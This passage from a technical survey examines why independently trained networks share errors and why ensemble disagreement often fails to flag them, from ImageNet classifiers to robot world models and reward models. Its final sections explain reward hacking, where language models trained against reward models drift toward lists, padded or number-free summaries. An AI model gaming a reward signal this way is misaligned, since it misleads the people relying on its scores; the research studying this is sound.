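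When the researchers removed the photographs that every network got right or every network got wrong, error consistency fell sharply, to near zero for many pairs of models. Some of this drop comes automatically from removing the photographs with the most extreme error rates. The drop still indicates that networks err fairly independently on the remaining photographs, where an ensemble can improve accuracy the most.

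### A shared order of learning

The same split appears long before training ends. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) followed 27 copies of ResNet-50 through training on ImageNet and recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly, $1 - e(x)$. Within a few passes through the data, nearly all the copies were wrong on most images and right on a small group. As training continued, images moved from the first group to the second, and few were in between at any time. When copies misclassified an image, they mostly gave the same wrong answer.

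Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early the copies learned it. Scores from two separate groups of 13 copies correlated at 0.99. ResNet-50's scores correlated at 0.97 with DenseNet's and 0.87 with AlexNet's. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others, which fits Inoue's finding that GoogLeNet corrected some of AlexNet's confident errors. Many of the images that all copies get wrong may come late in this order, past the point where that network stops improving.

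The images' order of difficulty also stayed almost the same when the researchers trained groups of networks on different random parts of the training set.

This regularity depends on both the networks and the data. It largely disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues trained networks on artificial striped patches, on points from two overlapping clouds or on photographs with shuffled labels. AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in a quite different order from the networks (correlation 0.35).

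Other aspects of learning vary more between seeds. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) measures how readily fine-tuned networks forget training images that they had classified correctly. In four settings with retinal scans and bird photographs, these measurements correlated at only 0.37 to 0.59 between seeds. An earlier version of the analysis found almost no correlation, but only because it matched images by their position in each run's training list, and the lists differed.

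Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues examined the space between images in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* by blending three CIFAR-10 training images at a time in 2,500 different proportions. They then compared the classes that two networks gave each blend. Over 500 such triples, two runs of ResNet-18 agreed on 84% of blends. Two runs of a small vision transformer agreed on 75%, and two runs of MLP-Mixer, which also has no convolutions, agreed on 67%. Wider convolutional networks agreed more.

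Agreement between runs was poor for networks with barely enough capacity to fit their training data. When a fifth of the training labels were random, such networks divided the input space into many small decision regions that changed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions, which varied less between runs.

A blend of a frog and an aeroplane has no true class, so these scores can't be used to count missed regions. They are still relevant to data gaps, because the blends lie where there are no training examples. If a wide convolutional network fills a gap wrongly, networks trained from most other seeds will probably fill it the same way.

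### Wrong labels and unclear pictures

Inoue's 43 mistakes were 0.86% of the photographs in the top band. Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels on 5.83% of the whole validation set, so the top band would contain about 290 wrong labels if they were spread evenly. They are probably rarer among the photographs that are easiest for a network to classify, but they could still account for all 43 mistakes. Inoue doesn't report checking the labels.

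Northcutt and colleagues' search for wrong labels makes this more plausible, because it found them where a network was confident and apparently mistaken. They used a trained ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 photographs, favouring those where it gave another class much higher probability than the labelled one. Five people then judged each photograph. Fewer than three of them supported the original label on 2,916 photographs. Of these, a majority preferred the network's answer on 1,428 and saw both classes on another 597.

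Meding and colleagues reply that label errors amplify the split between easy and hard images but do not cause it. Their figures partly support this. Of the 5,440 flagged photographs, 2,643 were ones on which the 11 varied models differed. At most 2,797 of the roughly 5,750 photographs that all those models got wrong were therefore flagged, which is less than half. The team also found the pattern on artificial images of random noise, whose labels are correct by construction.

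Later relabelling weakens the first part of this reply, because Volkov and colleagues found about 12% of the labels wrong, twice as many as Northcutt and colleagues had found. That is about 6,000 photographs, but the 13 ResNet-18 variants all failed on about 7,150. Even if every wrong label fell in that group, more than a thousand correctly labelled photographs would remain. Wrong labels therefore can't explain all the errors these networks share, though they may explain most of the confident ones.

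Only 1,892 photographs were misclassified by all 66 of Guo's classifiers, mostly because the labels were wrong. So of the 7,150 photographs that every ResNet-18 variant got wrong, at least 5,200 had a label that at least one of the 66 matched. Some of those matches may be luck, or a network reproducing a wrong label. Still, other networks can avoid many of the errors that persist across variants of one network.

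A picture can also be unclear even when its label is correct. Meding and colleagues showed nine people pairs of photographs, one that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, and asked which was easier for a network. The participants chose correctly 81% of the time. Eight people then rated 300 photographs on whether they had a clear main subject and how odd the presentation was. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on photographs with a clear main subject and 37% on those without one. Accuracy was 61% when the raters found the presentation normal and 34% when they found it very odd.

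These two kinds of difficulty need different explanations. When an image has no clear main subject, the network may have named another object in the picture. An object seen from a strange angle may still have a clear label, and the error may come from a lack of similar training examples.

In medicine, networks can make errors because of the images themselves. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on magnified images of skin disease. All five designs misclassified the same images far more often than chance would predict. Six experienced dermatologists then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

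On the images that the networks got right, the doctors' agreement with the labels was 0.61, on the same scale as error consistency. On the images that the networks got wrong, it was 0.08, barely above chance, and the doctors also agreed less with one another. They found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the control group contained only images that were easy for networks. But these shared errors still differ from the errors on white dogs, which any person would recognise.

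### Recent tests on crops and corals

Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) varied both the model design and the random seed in *Ten Architectures, One Error*. They compared ten kinds of model, from a random forest to a transformer, on classifying land cover in an aerial image of farmland that records 204 wavelengths at each pixel. They kept the test pixels away from the training pixels.

With one seed, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels. For 1,156 of those pixels, all ten models were wrong under all five seeds. In most of the errors on the 1,779 pixels, the models mistook class 8 for class 15. They did this in 14,842 predictions and made the reverse mistake in only 424.

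Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes have ambiguous spectra, but another of their results suggests that a data gap contributes. When they drew the same number of training pixels at random from the whole scene, one network's average score across classes rose from 0.837 to 0.945. That network takes only one pixel at a time as input, so the gain did not come from neighbouring pixels, but it now had training examples from the same parts of the fields. New examples would not have helped it separate identical spectra. However, the scores cover all 16 classes, so we cannot tell from them how many of the 1,156 pixels the new training examples would have fixed.

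*ReefNet* (2025) compares two current models, BioCLIP2 and Qwen3-VL, on 23,043 images of coral. When BioCLIP2 was wrong with confidence above 0.90, Qwen3-VL gave the same wrong genus in 280 cases and the right genus in 273. By contrast, a new seed changed 3 of the 182 mistakes in Inoue's top two bands. The comparison is only rough because the tasks and confidence levels differ.

Both coral models failed together on 31% of images of the genus *Gardineroseris* and 28% of *Acanthastrea*, but on less than 2% of images of each of the four most common genera. One possible explanation is that there were too few training images of the rarer corals.

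### Why lucky seeds do not carry over

Training many times and keeping the best run would be worthwhile if runs varied much in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest runs exceeded 95%, with about a tenth fewer errors than average.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 percentage points above average on the second. He estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, his estimate was 0.034 points.

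Errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% did so for another. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% actually did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

This has a consequence for missed regions that Jordan doesn't draw. Suppose a share $p$ of runs classified a whole group of images correctly and all other runs got the whole group wrong. Any two images from the group would then be right together in a share $p$ of runs. Independence would predict $p^2$, so the difference is

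$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This exceeds 2 percentage points whenever $p$ lies between about 2% and 98%. The CIFAR-10 test set therefore contains almost no groups of images that a sizeable share of runs learn as a whole and the other runs miss. This test would not detect a region that every run misses, because its errors do not vary between runs, or a region that fewer than 2% of runs learn.

Other properties can depend much more on the seed than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change alters the predicted class. This share differed by up to 83 percentage points across 10 seeds, whereas ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.5 points across 50 seeds in an earlier study. Seeds that did well on one test set also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 0.96 and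 0.46, so a lucky seed can be a real improvement for this property, though not for accuracy on familiar images.

### What calibration allows

Jordan traces the variation between runs to class-wise calibration, a property he credits to Jiang and colleagues. Runs are calibrated in this sense if, among the test images that a share $q$ of runs assign to a given class, a share $q$ belong to that class. For instance, among images that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat", 30% to 40% are cats. Repeated runs come close to this on familiar data.

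Calibration here refers to the votes of many runs. A single network's reported confidence is often too high. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), one network's confidence averaged 98.1% on 1,000 images, while its accuracy was 92.4%.

Calibration limits how common unanimous errors can be. If 99% of runs call an image "cat", a calibrated ensemble is wrong on 1% of such images, and if all runs do, it is never wrong. Real ensembles are only approximately calibrated, so some unanimous errors remain. If accuracy on unanimous predictions is within one percentage point of 100%, at most 1% of those predictions are wrong.

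Jiang and colleagues proved that two runs in a calibrated ensemble disagree about as often as each one is wrong. In Inoue's top confidence band, the first GoogLeNet was wrong on 43 of 5,000 photographs, but the two networks disagreed on only 2. The comparison is approximate, because Inoue grouped the photographs by one network's confidence and not by the votes of many. It suggests that shared confident errors were more common than they would be in a calibrated ensemble, but by less than one percentage point, which wrong labels could easily account for.

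Meding and colleagues' 14.3% is too small to show up as poor calibration when spread across ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Calibration requires that an image never belong to a class that no run gives it, and the 14.3% implies only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that a photograph belongs to any particular class of that kind. The limit is therefore useful only for wrong answers that nearly all runs share, not for images on which the runs' wrong answers are scattered.

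Even when every run gives the same answer, calibration constrains only the average error rate over a test set. Suppose every run calls 501 test photographs "cat", of which 500 show cats and one shows a white dog. The runs are wrong on 0.2% of these photographs, so they look well calibrated, but they may misclassify every white dog. If they do, their unanimous answer will be wrong on 17% of a new set of 500 cats and 100 white dogs. The error rate rises, even though the networks are unchanged, because a region that was rare in the test set is common in the new one.

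Runs can also differ more on new kinds of images. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. Hacohen and colleagues found that their 27 networks agreed less as test images became less like the training images.

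More variation between seeds does not guarantee that one of them gets a particular region right. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT differed widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped, but all of them failed on nearly every passive sentence.

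## Whether disagreement among retrained models gives a warning

Training a model several times shows where the runs disagree, even without correct labels. People usually hope that disagreement marks uncertain predictions, so that someone can check them. Disagreement among the 100 copies of BERT would have flagged many sentences with the subject and object swapped, but almost none of the passive sentences, where nearly all the copies made the same mistake.

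In a two-class task, two runs disagree on an input when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability of this is

$$2e(1-e)$$

The probability that two runs disagree is 0.095 when $e(x) = 0.05$ and also when $e(x) = 0.95$. Agreement between runs therefore shows that $e(x)$ is near 0 or near 1, but not which. On familiar test data $e(x)$ is usually near 0, so agreement is normally a good sign.

### Noise and ignorance

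Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog, more training won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of the true function that links inputs to classes, and better data or a better model can reduce it. Uncertainty about a missed region is epistemic, because a correct answer exists and the model has not learned it.

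The standard way to separate the two in an ensemble uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has probability 1, to 1 bit, when both have probability 0.5. The entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

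$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first two rows below follow the two extreme cases in *JUCAL* (2026), where every member is undecided or the members are sure of different classes. The last two rows show the grey dog and the white dog from the brightness example.

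| Photograph | Members' probabilities of "cat" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar animal | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Grey dog | 0.55, 0.45, 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| White dog | 0.9999, 0.9999, 0.9998 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The white dog scores close to zero on both kinds of uncertainty, although all three networks are wrong about it. Each network's prediction is confident, so the aleatoric estimate is low, and the predictions agree, so the epistemic estimate is low too. The grey dog gets a high total uncertainty, but nearly all of it counts as noise, even though a person would easily see that the animal is a dog.

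A different formula would not help with the white dog. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proposes another measure of epistemic uncertainty and proves that it is also zero whenever the members give identical predictions.

### A region where the whole ensemble was wrong

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- **Approximation error:** even the best setting of the weights does not give the true function.
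- **Estimation bias:** the typical trained model differs systematically from the best one the network could represent, because the data are limited or the training method holds the model back.
- **Data uncertainty:** another training set from the same source would have produced a different model.
- **Procedural uncertainty:** another seed would have produced a different model.
- **Distributional uncertainty:** the inputs in use differ from those in training.

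An ensemble of models that differ only in their random seeds measures only procedural uncertainty. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, had already made a similar distinction between uncertainty due to the model, the data and the training procedure. They now call that paper a preliminary draft and consider some of its assumptions too restrictive.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a task with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, where the network predicts a number:

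$$y = \sin\left(\frac{1}{5(x + 0.16)^3}\right) + \text{noise}$$

The noise has standard deviation $x^2$. The curve goes through about seven and a half full waves to the left of $x = 0.4$, where there is very little noise. It is smooth to the right, but the noise there is heavy. Only about 18% of the inputs fall on the left, so a training set of 100 points has around 18 with which to trace those waves.

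Each network in the ensemble outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise. On the left, the ensemble's predictions were systematically wrong, yet its members barely disagreed, so the epistemic estimate was low. The noise estimate, on the other hand, was far too high. This happens because the training objective rewards a network for making its noise estimate match the errors it sees. If $f$ is the true curve, $\hat f$ the prediction and $\sigma^2$ the true noise variance, the expected estimate is

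$$(f - \hat f)^2 + \sigma^2$$

A network that is off by 0.5 where the noise has standard deviation 0.01 will therefore report noise of about 0.5.

With 100 training points, the variance among members averaged 0.007 over the test inputs. The average bias was 0.147, and its square, 0.022, was three times the variance. With 500 points, the variance fell to 0.004 and the bias to 0.100, so the squared bias was still more than twice the variance. The members agreed more closely but were still wrong on the left. Jiménez and colleagues tested seven other methods and found that those with low epistemic estimates all overestimated the noise there. Some Bayesian methods gave much higher epistemic estimates on small training sets, which the researchers think is because they failed to learn the function.

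In this example the total uncertainty still gives some warning, because the model's errors on the training points on the left raise the noise estimate. A data gap contains no such points, so the training photographs give no evidence that the network is wrong about white dogs, and both the noise and epistemic estimates stay low. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

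### How much of the variance comes from the seed

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a more favourable conclusion about ensembles. The study trained ensembles on many reweighted copies of each training set and split the entropy-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. It then compared the seed part with the estimate from an ordinary ensemble trained on the original data.

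| Task | Data part, relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble's estimate, relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The seed part was larger in every task, and ordinary ensembles captured most of it. The data part was relatively largest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. Jiménez and colleagues found something similar when they predicted the length of New York taxi trips with 500 networks, trained on 100 separate parts of the data with five seeds each. The seed accounted for most of the variance, and an ordinary ensemble's estimate was close to the seed part but usually below the total.

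The two studies are compatible because variance, as the earlier formula showed, leaves out bias. An ensemble can capture nearly all of the variance and still not reveal a large error. For the white dog, the squared error in the probability of "cat" is 0.9997, while the variance across the three seeds is about 0.000000004. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* avoids the issue of bias by assuming that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, and that training will reach it with enough data. It acknowledges that this assumption is doubtful for deep networks.

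The assumption matters for the study's advice that people who want less uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. That may be right for variance, but it would be bad advice for someone whose model has missed a region. Reweighting, like resampling, cannot fill a data gap, so the study's "data part" cannot include the gap's effect. Models that predict numbers have the same problem. Bahl and colleagues point out that a bias common to all members also makes the ensemble's uncertainty estimate unreliable.

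Disagreement can vanish even when every retrained model correctly gives an uncertain prediction. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a task in which a hidden coin toss decides whether inputs of a certain kind belong to the first class 10% or 90% of the time. The training data contain no information about the toss, so the best prediction is 50%. Uncertainty about the toss accounts for 0.53 bits of the uncertainty in that prediction. A few labelled inputs of that kind would remove most of those 0.53 bits, but more examples of the kind already in the training data would remove none.

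Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this task. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000, because every network had learned to answer 50%. Total uncertainty remained high, so the ensemble was not overconfident, but its uncertainty was counted as noise rather than ignorance. Someone relying on that split would wrongly conclude that more data could not help.

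### Why seeds often disagree far from the data

The argument for ensembles is based on inputs unlike anything in the training set. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* illustrates this with networks that classify handwritten digits. Given a drawing of a shoe, one network may classify it as a "2" with complete confidence. Training hardly constrains a network's output for shoes, so networks with other starting weights tend to predict other digits. If five networks each give probability 0.99 to a different digit, their average gives each digit at most about 0.2. No digit is correct for a shoe, but the ensemble's low confidence is a useful warning.

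This works only if different seeds fill the gap differently. Young derives a formula that shows what this depends on, for a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples cover, and the random starting values survive in all other directions. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance among trained models at an input $x$ is

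$$\alpha^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$$

where $x_\perp$ is the part of $x$ in the directions that no training example covers.

The formula can be applied to the pets. Let each animal have two features, a brightness of 3 for white or −3 for black, and whiskers of 1 for a cat or −1 for a dog. The training set contains white cats, with a target score of 1, and black dogs, with a target score of −1. Averaged over seeds, the trained weights are 0.3 for brightness and 0.1 for whiskers. Brightness gets the larger weight only because its values are larger. A white dog then scores

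$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

on average, which makes it a cat. The part of its features that the training examples do not cover has squared length 3.6, so the standard deviation across seeds is about $1.9\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, fewer than 2 seeds in 100,000 give the white dog a negative score, so the ensemble is wrong without any warning. With $\alpha = 1$, about 34% of seeds do, and the disagreement is obvious. The training data are the same in both cases, and the average score is wrong in both. How clear a warning the disagreement gives depends on the size of the starting weights, which whoever sets up the training chooses for other reasons.

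Real networks are not linear, but similar conditions apply. Networks trained with different seeds disagree in a gap when the training data leave the answer open, no strong inductive bias settles it, and the networks' features distinguish the new inputs from familiar ones. Images of shoes often meet these conditions for a digit classifier, but photographs of white dogs do not if every network represents photographs only by their brightness. Google PAIR also notes that this disagreement depends heavily on the network's form and is stronger for networks with bent boundaries than for models with straight ones.

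Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested the idea on images that differed less from the training data than a shoe does from digits. They trained ten five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. Members disagreed more on these images than on familiar ones, but they were also individually less confident, which explained almost all of the increase. Disagreement was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar images when the members' average uncertainty was the same.

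Abe and colleagues also use an identity that makes clear what disagreement measures. The Brier score is a measure of error that adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For any input,

$$\text{average Brier score of members} - \text{Brier score of ensemble} = \text{variance among members}$$

Disagreement therefore equals the amount by which averaging improves the score on that input, but it does not measure the error that remains. For the white dog, every member scores nearly 2, the worst possible value, and so does the ensemble.

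An ensemble and a single wider network helped on largely the same images, so disagreement may point to errors that extra capacity would reduce. But some of these errors occur without disagreement, since Inoue's small networks agreed on the corner that a larger network learned.

Disagreement is not always the best way to find even ordinary errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) used simulated classification tasks to compare ways of choosing a fixed number of predictions for a person to review. Choosing by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than choosing by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The simulation left out systematic errors that all members share, and the white dog would rank near the bottom by either measure.

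### Less disagreement among larger networks

Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained networks of several widths on handwritten digits, with ten seeds at each width. Wider networks were about as accurate as narrow ones but gave lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits, and pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data. Somepalli and colleagues similarly found that wider convolutional networks agree more about blends of training images.

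Kirsch explains this by proposing that a wide network already acts like an average of many smaller ones. He first showed the effect in ordinary ensembles by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaging each group's predictions, and measuring the disagreement between groups. The disagreement shrank as the groups got larger, because averages over many seeds all approach the same prediction. If a wide network averages over its own parts in a similar way, retrained copies of it should also disagree less as the network gets wider.

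To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of weights. The smaller networks recovered much of the missing disagreement. He says the result is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

A lower level of disagreement can still be informative if it stays higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. It stayed higher in Kirsch's digit experiment, where disagreement separated digits from clothing slightly better in wider networks. He cites another study, on CIFAR-10, in which the separation was much worse in wider networks. A fixed alarm threshold is risky in either case, because one that suits a small network may rarely trigger for a large one. Agreement among large networks is also weaker evidence that they are right, since they tend to agree whether or not they are.

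### Tests on models that predict a robot's surroundings

Several studies from 2026 tested disagreement in world models, which predict what will happen after a robot acts. A robot can plan with a world model and use disagreement among several copies to decide when to stop trusting it. These models predict future states instead of classes, so the evidence bears only indirectly on classifiers. It is still useful because the researchers could change the robot's environment and measure the resulting error.

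Disagreement tracked error fairly well in familiar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement among five seeds ranked predictions by error, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.68 for actions like those of a robot carrying out its task, but only 0.03 for random actions, too small to distinguish from zero.

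Disagreement can also rank errors well but underestimate their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied a model of a walking robot in which disagreement ranked errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But the errors were larger than the disagreement implied, even one step ahead. The squared error was 2.6 times what the spread implied for five separately trained networks, and 7.6 times for ensembles whose members shared most of their weights. Both figures come from only four short trajectories.

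The closest parallel to a missed region is an experiment in *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026), in which three networks predicted the movement of a block pushed by a simulated robot. When the floor became slippery partway through, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

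Khan and Šiljak traced this to the networks having learned to ignore the block's motion. Each network received three successive images, which showed how the block was moving. When the researchers replaced the earlier images with copies of the latest one, removing all signs of motion, the error barely changed, even on the slippery floor. In training, the block had moved only when pushed, so the networks could do well without tracking its motion. None of them tracked it, so a change that only the motion revealed would not make their predictions disagree. The researchers therefore doubt that more varied starting weights would help.

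The study covers one task, and its three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they replicate. However, the published model ignored motion in the same way, so short training is unlikely to be the cause.

The slippery floor did roughly double one signal, the gap between the predicted features of the next image and its actual features. A robot can check this gap a moment after every action, when the next image arrives, but a classifier's prediction can be checked only when someone supplies the correct label.

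## Shared errors in language models and reward models

A language model is a kind of classifier, because it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers can retrain a digit classifier or a small world model many times, but a large language model usually costs too much for that. Most studies of shared errors in language models instead compare different models or draw several answers from one model. Only the first row of this table describes a direct test of new seeds.

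| What the researchers repeat | What varies | What a recurring error shows about seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training of one model | The seed | It gives a direct estimate of $e(x)$ |
| A question, put to different models | Data, size, design and training method, as well as the seed | The error survives changes larger than a new seed, so reruns of any one model would probably share it |
| A question, put to one model several times | Only the random choice of each token | This trained model favours the wrong answer, but another run might not |

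If different models disagree, the reason may be their data or design, so the disagreement does not show that a new seed would help.

Models can share a wrong answer without having missed a region. The answer key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or one wrong option may be unusually plausible. A question is also only one input, while a missed region would contain many related questions that the models get wrong.

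### Reward models and reward hacking

The closest thing to a seed test at this scale concerns reward models, which score the responses of a language model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. If it gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A is the better one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reward model is therefore a two-class classifier of pairs, and the gap between the scores determines its confidence.

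Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Both methods favor high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. The result is reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in quality. Responses from a region too rare to affect a test score can therefore become common in the language model's output.

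### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch on web text at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the data for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. Each member of a pretraining ensemble starts from its own pretrained model.

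The pretraining seed changed the training data as well as the starting weights. Pretraining ended before a full pass through the web text, so each copy saw a different random sample of it. Any advantage of pretraining ensembles may come partly from this difference in data.

The 25 models performed alike on ordinary test data. The largest ones picked the better of two summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing among many candidates. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models ranked the same summary highest 43% of the time if they shared pretraining, and 26% of the time if they didn't. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how much training runs can differ, as results from the MultiBERTs had also suggested.

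Both kinds of ensemble chose better responses than a single reward model when they averaged their members' scores. For the largest reward models, the table shows the share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the original language model.

| Task | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
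| Replies by an assistant, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The judge here was a still larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share the smaller models' errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on those preferences. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles over single models, but on the assistant's replies they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

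The gap between the ensembles was wider under reinforcement learning, which optimizes more strongly against the reward model. The next table shows the larger reward model's score for an assistant trained against the smallest reward models. A lower penalty lets the assistant move further from its starting point.

| Penalty | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
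| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, quality was already falling at a penalty of 0.05. The ensembles delayed the decline, and the pretraining ensemble lost much less quality, but all three had dropped below their best at a penalty of 0.025.

### Five errors that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the language models had changed under reinforcement learning, and found five that a pretraining ensemble did not prevent:

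- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied more, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post doubled.
- Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers.

Neither kind of ensemble helped much on the news task. The researchers suspect that every reward model led to the same easy strategy of writing short summaries without numbers, which contain little that can be false.

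A slight preference in the training data can explain some of this. People preferred Reddit summaries that were a little longer. Suppose that every reward model learned to add 0.01 to the score per extra character. If two summaries differed by 20 characters, each model would give the longer one a 0.55 probability of being preferred, which may be about right. If they differed by 300 characters, the probability would be 0.95. The preference data contained few summaries that long, so nothing in training corrected the trend, and the models' shared inductive bias led them all to extend it wrongly in the same direction. This doesn't explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies.

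The evidence that every seed produces these errors is limited. Even if five pretraining seeds all share an error, up to 45% of seeds could still avoid it, at the 5% level. Training against individual ensemble members produced lists at a rate near 50% for only three of the five. Training against the whole ensemble gave about the same rate, so averaging preserved those three members' bias towards lists. The researchers also used other models to judge quality, and they measured how common each pattern was without asking people how much it harmed the responses.

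### Theory of evaluator ensembles

Two papers from 2026 analyze what averaging can do for reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) starts from the exact solution of the reinforcement learning problem. With penalty $\lambda$, the best trained model multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

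This magnifies small errors in the score. If a reward model overrates one response by one point, that response's odds relative to accurately scored ones rise by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$, 55 when $\lambda = 0.25$ and about 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then consider reward models from separate training runs. As the number $n$ of reward models grows, a language model trained on their average score approaches the quality it would reach with the mean score over all possible runs. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A large ensemble removes the problem if the mean score is correct, but if the mean is biased, adding reward models only brings the language model closer to the biased result. They attribute the errors that survived in the earlier study to such a bias, but ran no ensemble experiments of their own.

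Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, add an account of what disagreement can reveal. Let each judge's error on a response be $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and $u_j$ belongs to judge $j$ alone. Averaging shrinks only the separate errors, as with the variance formula earlier. If those errors are independent across $J$ judges, the average disagreement is

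$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

An error $c$ shared by all the judges does not appear in the disagreement between their scores, and there is a proof that no calculation on the scores can recover it. If three judges give a response 8, 8 and 9, the scores fit a true quality of 8 with almost no error, but they fit a true quality of 3 with a common error of 5 just as well. Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a checked answer.

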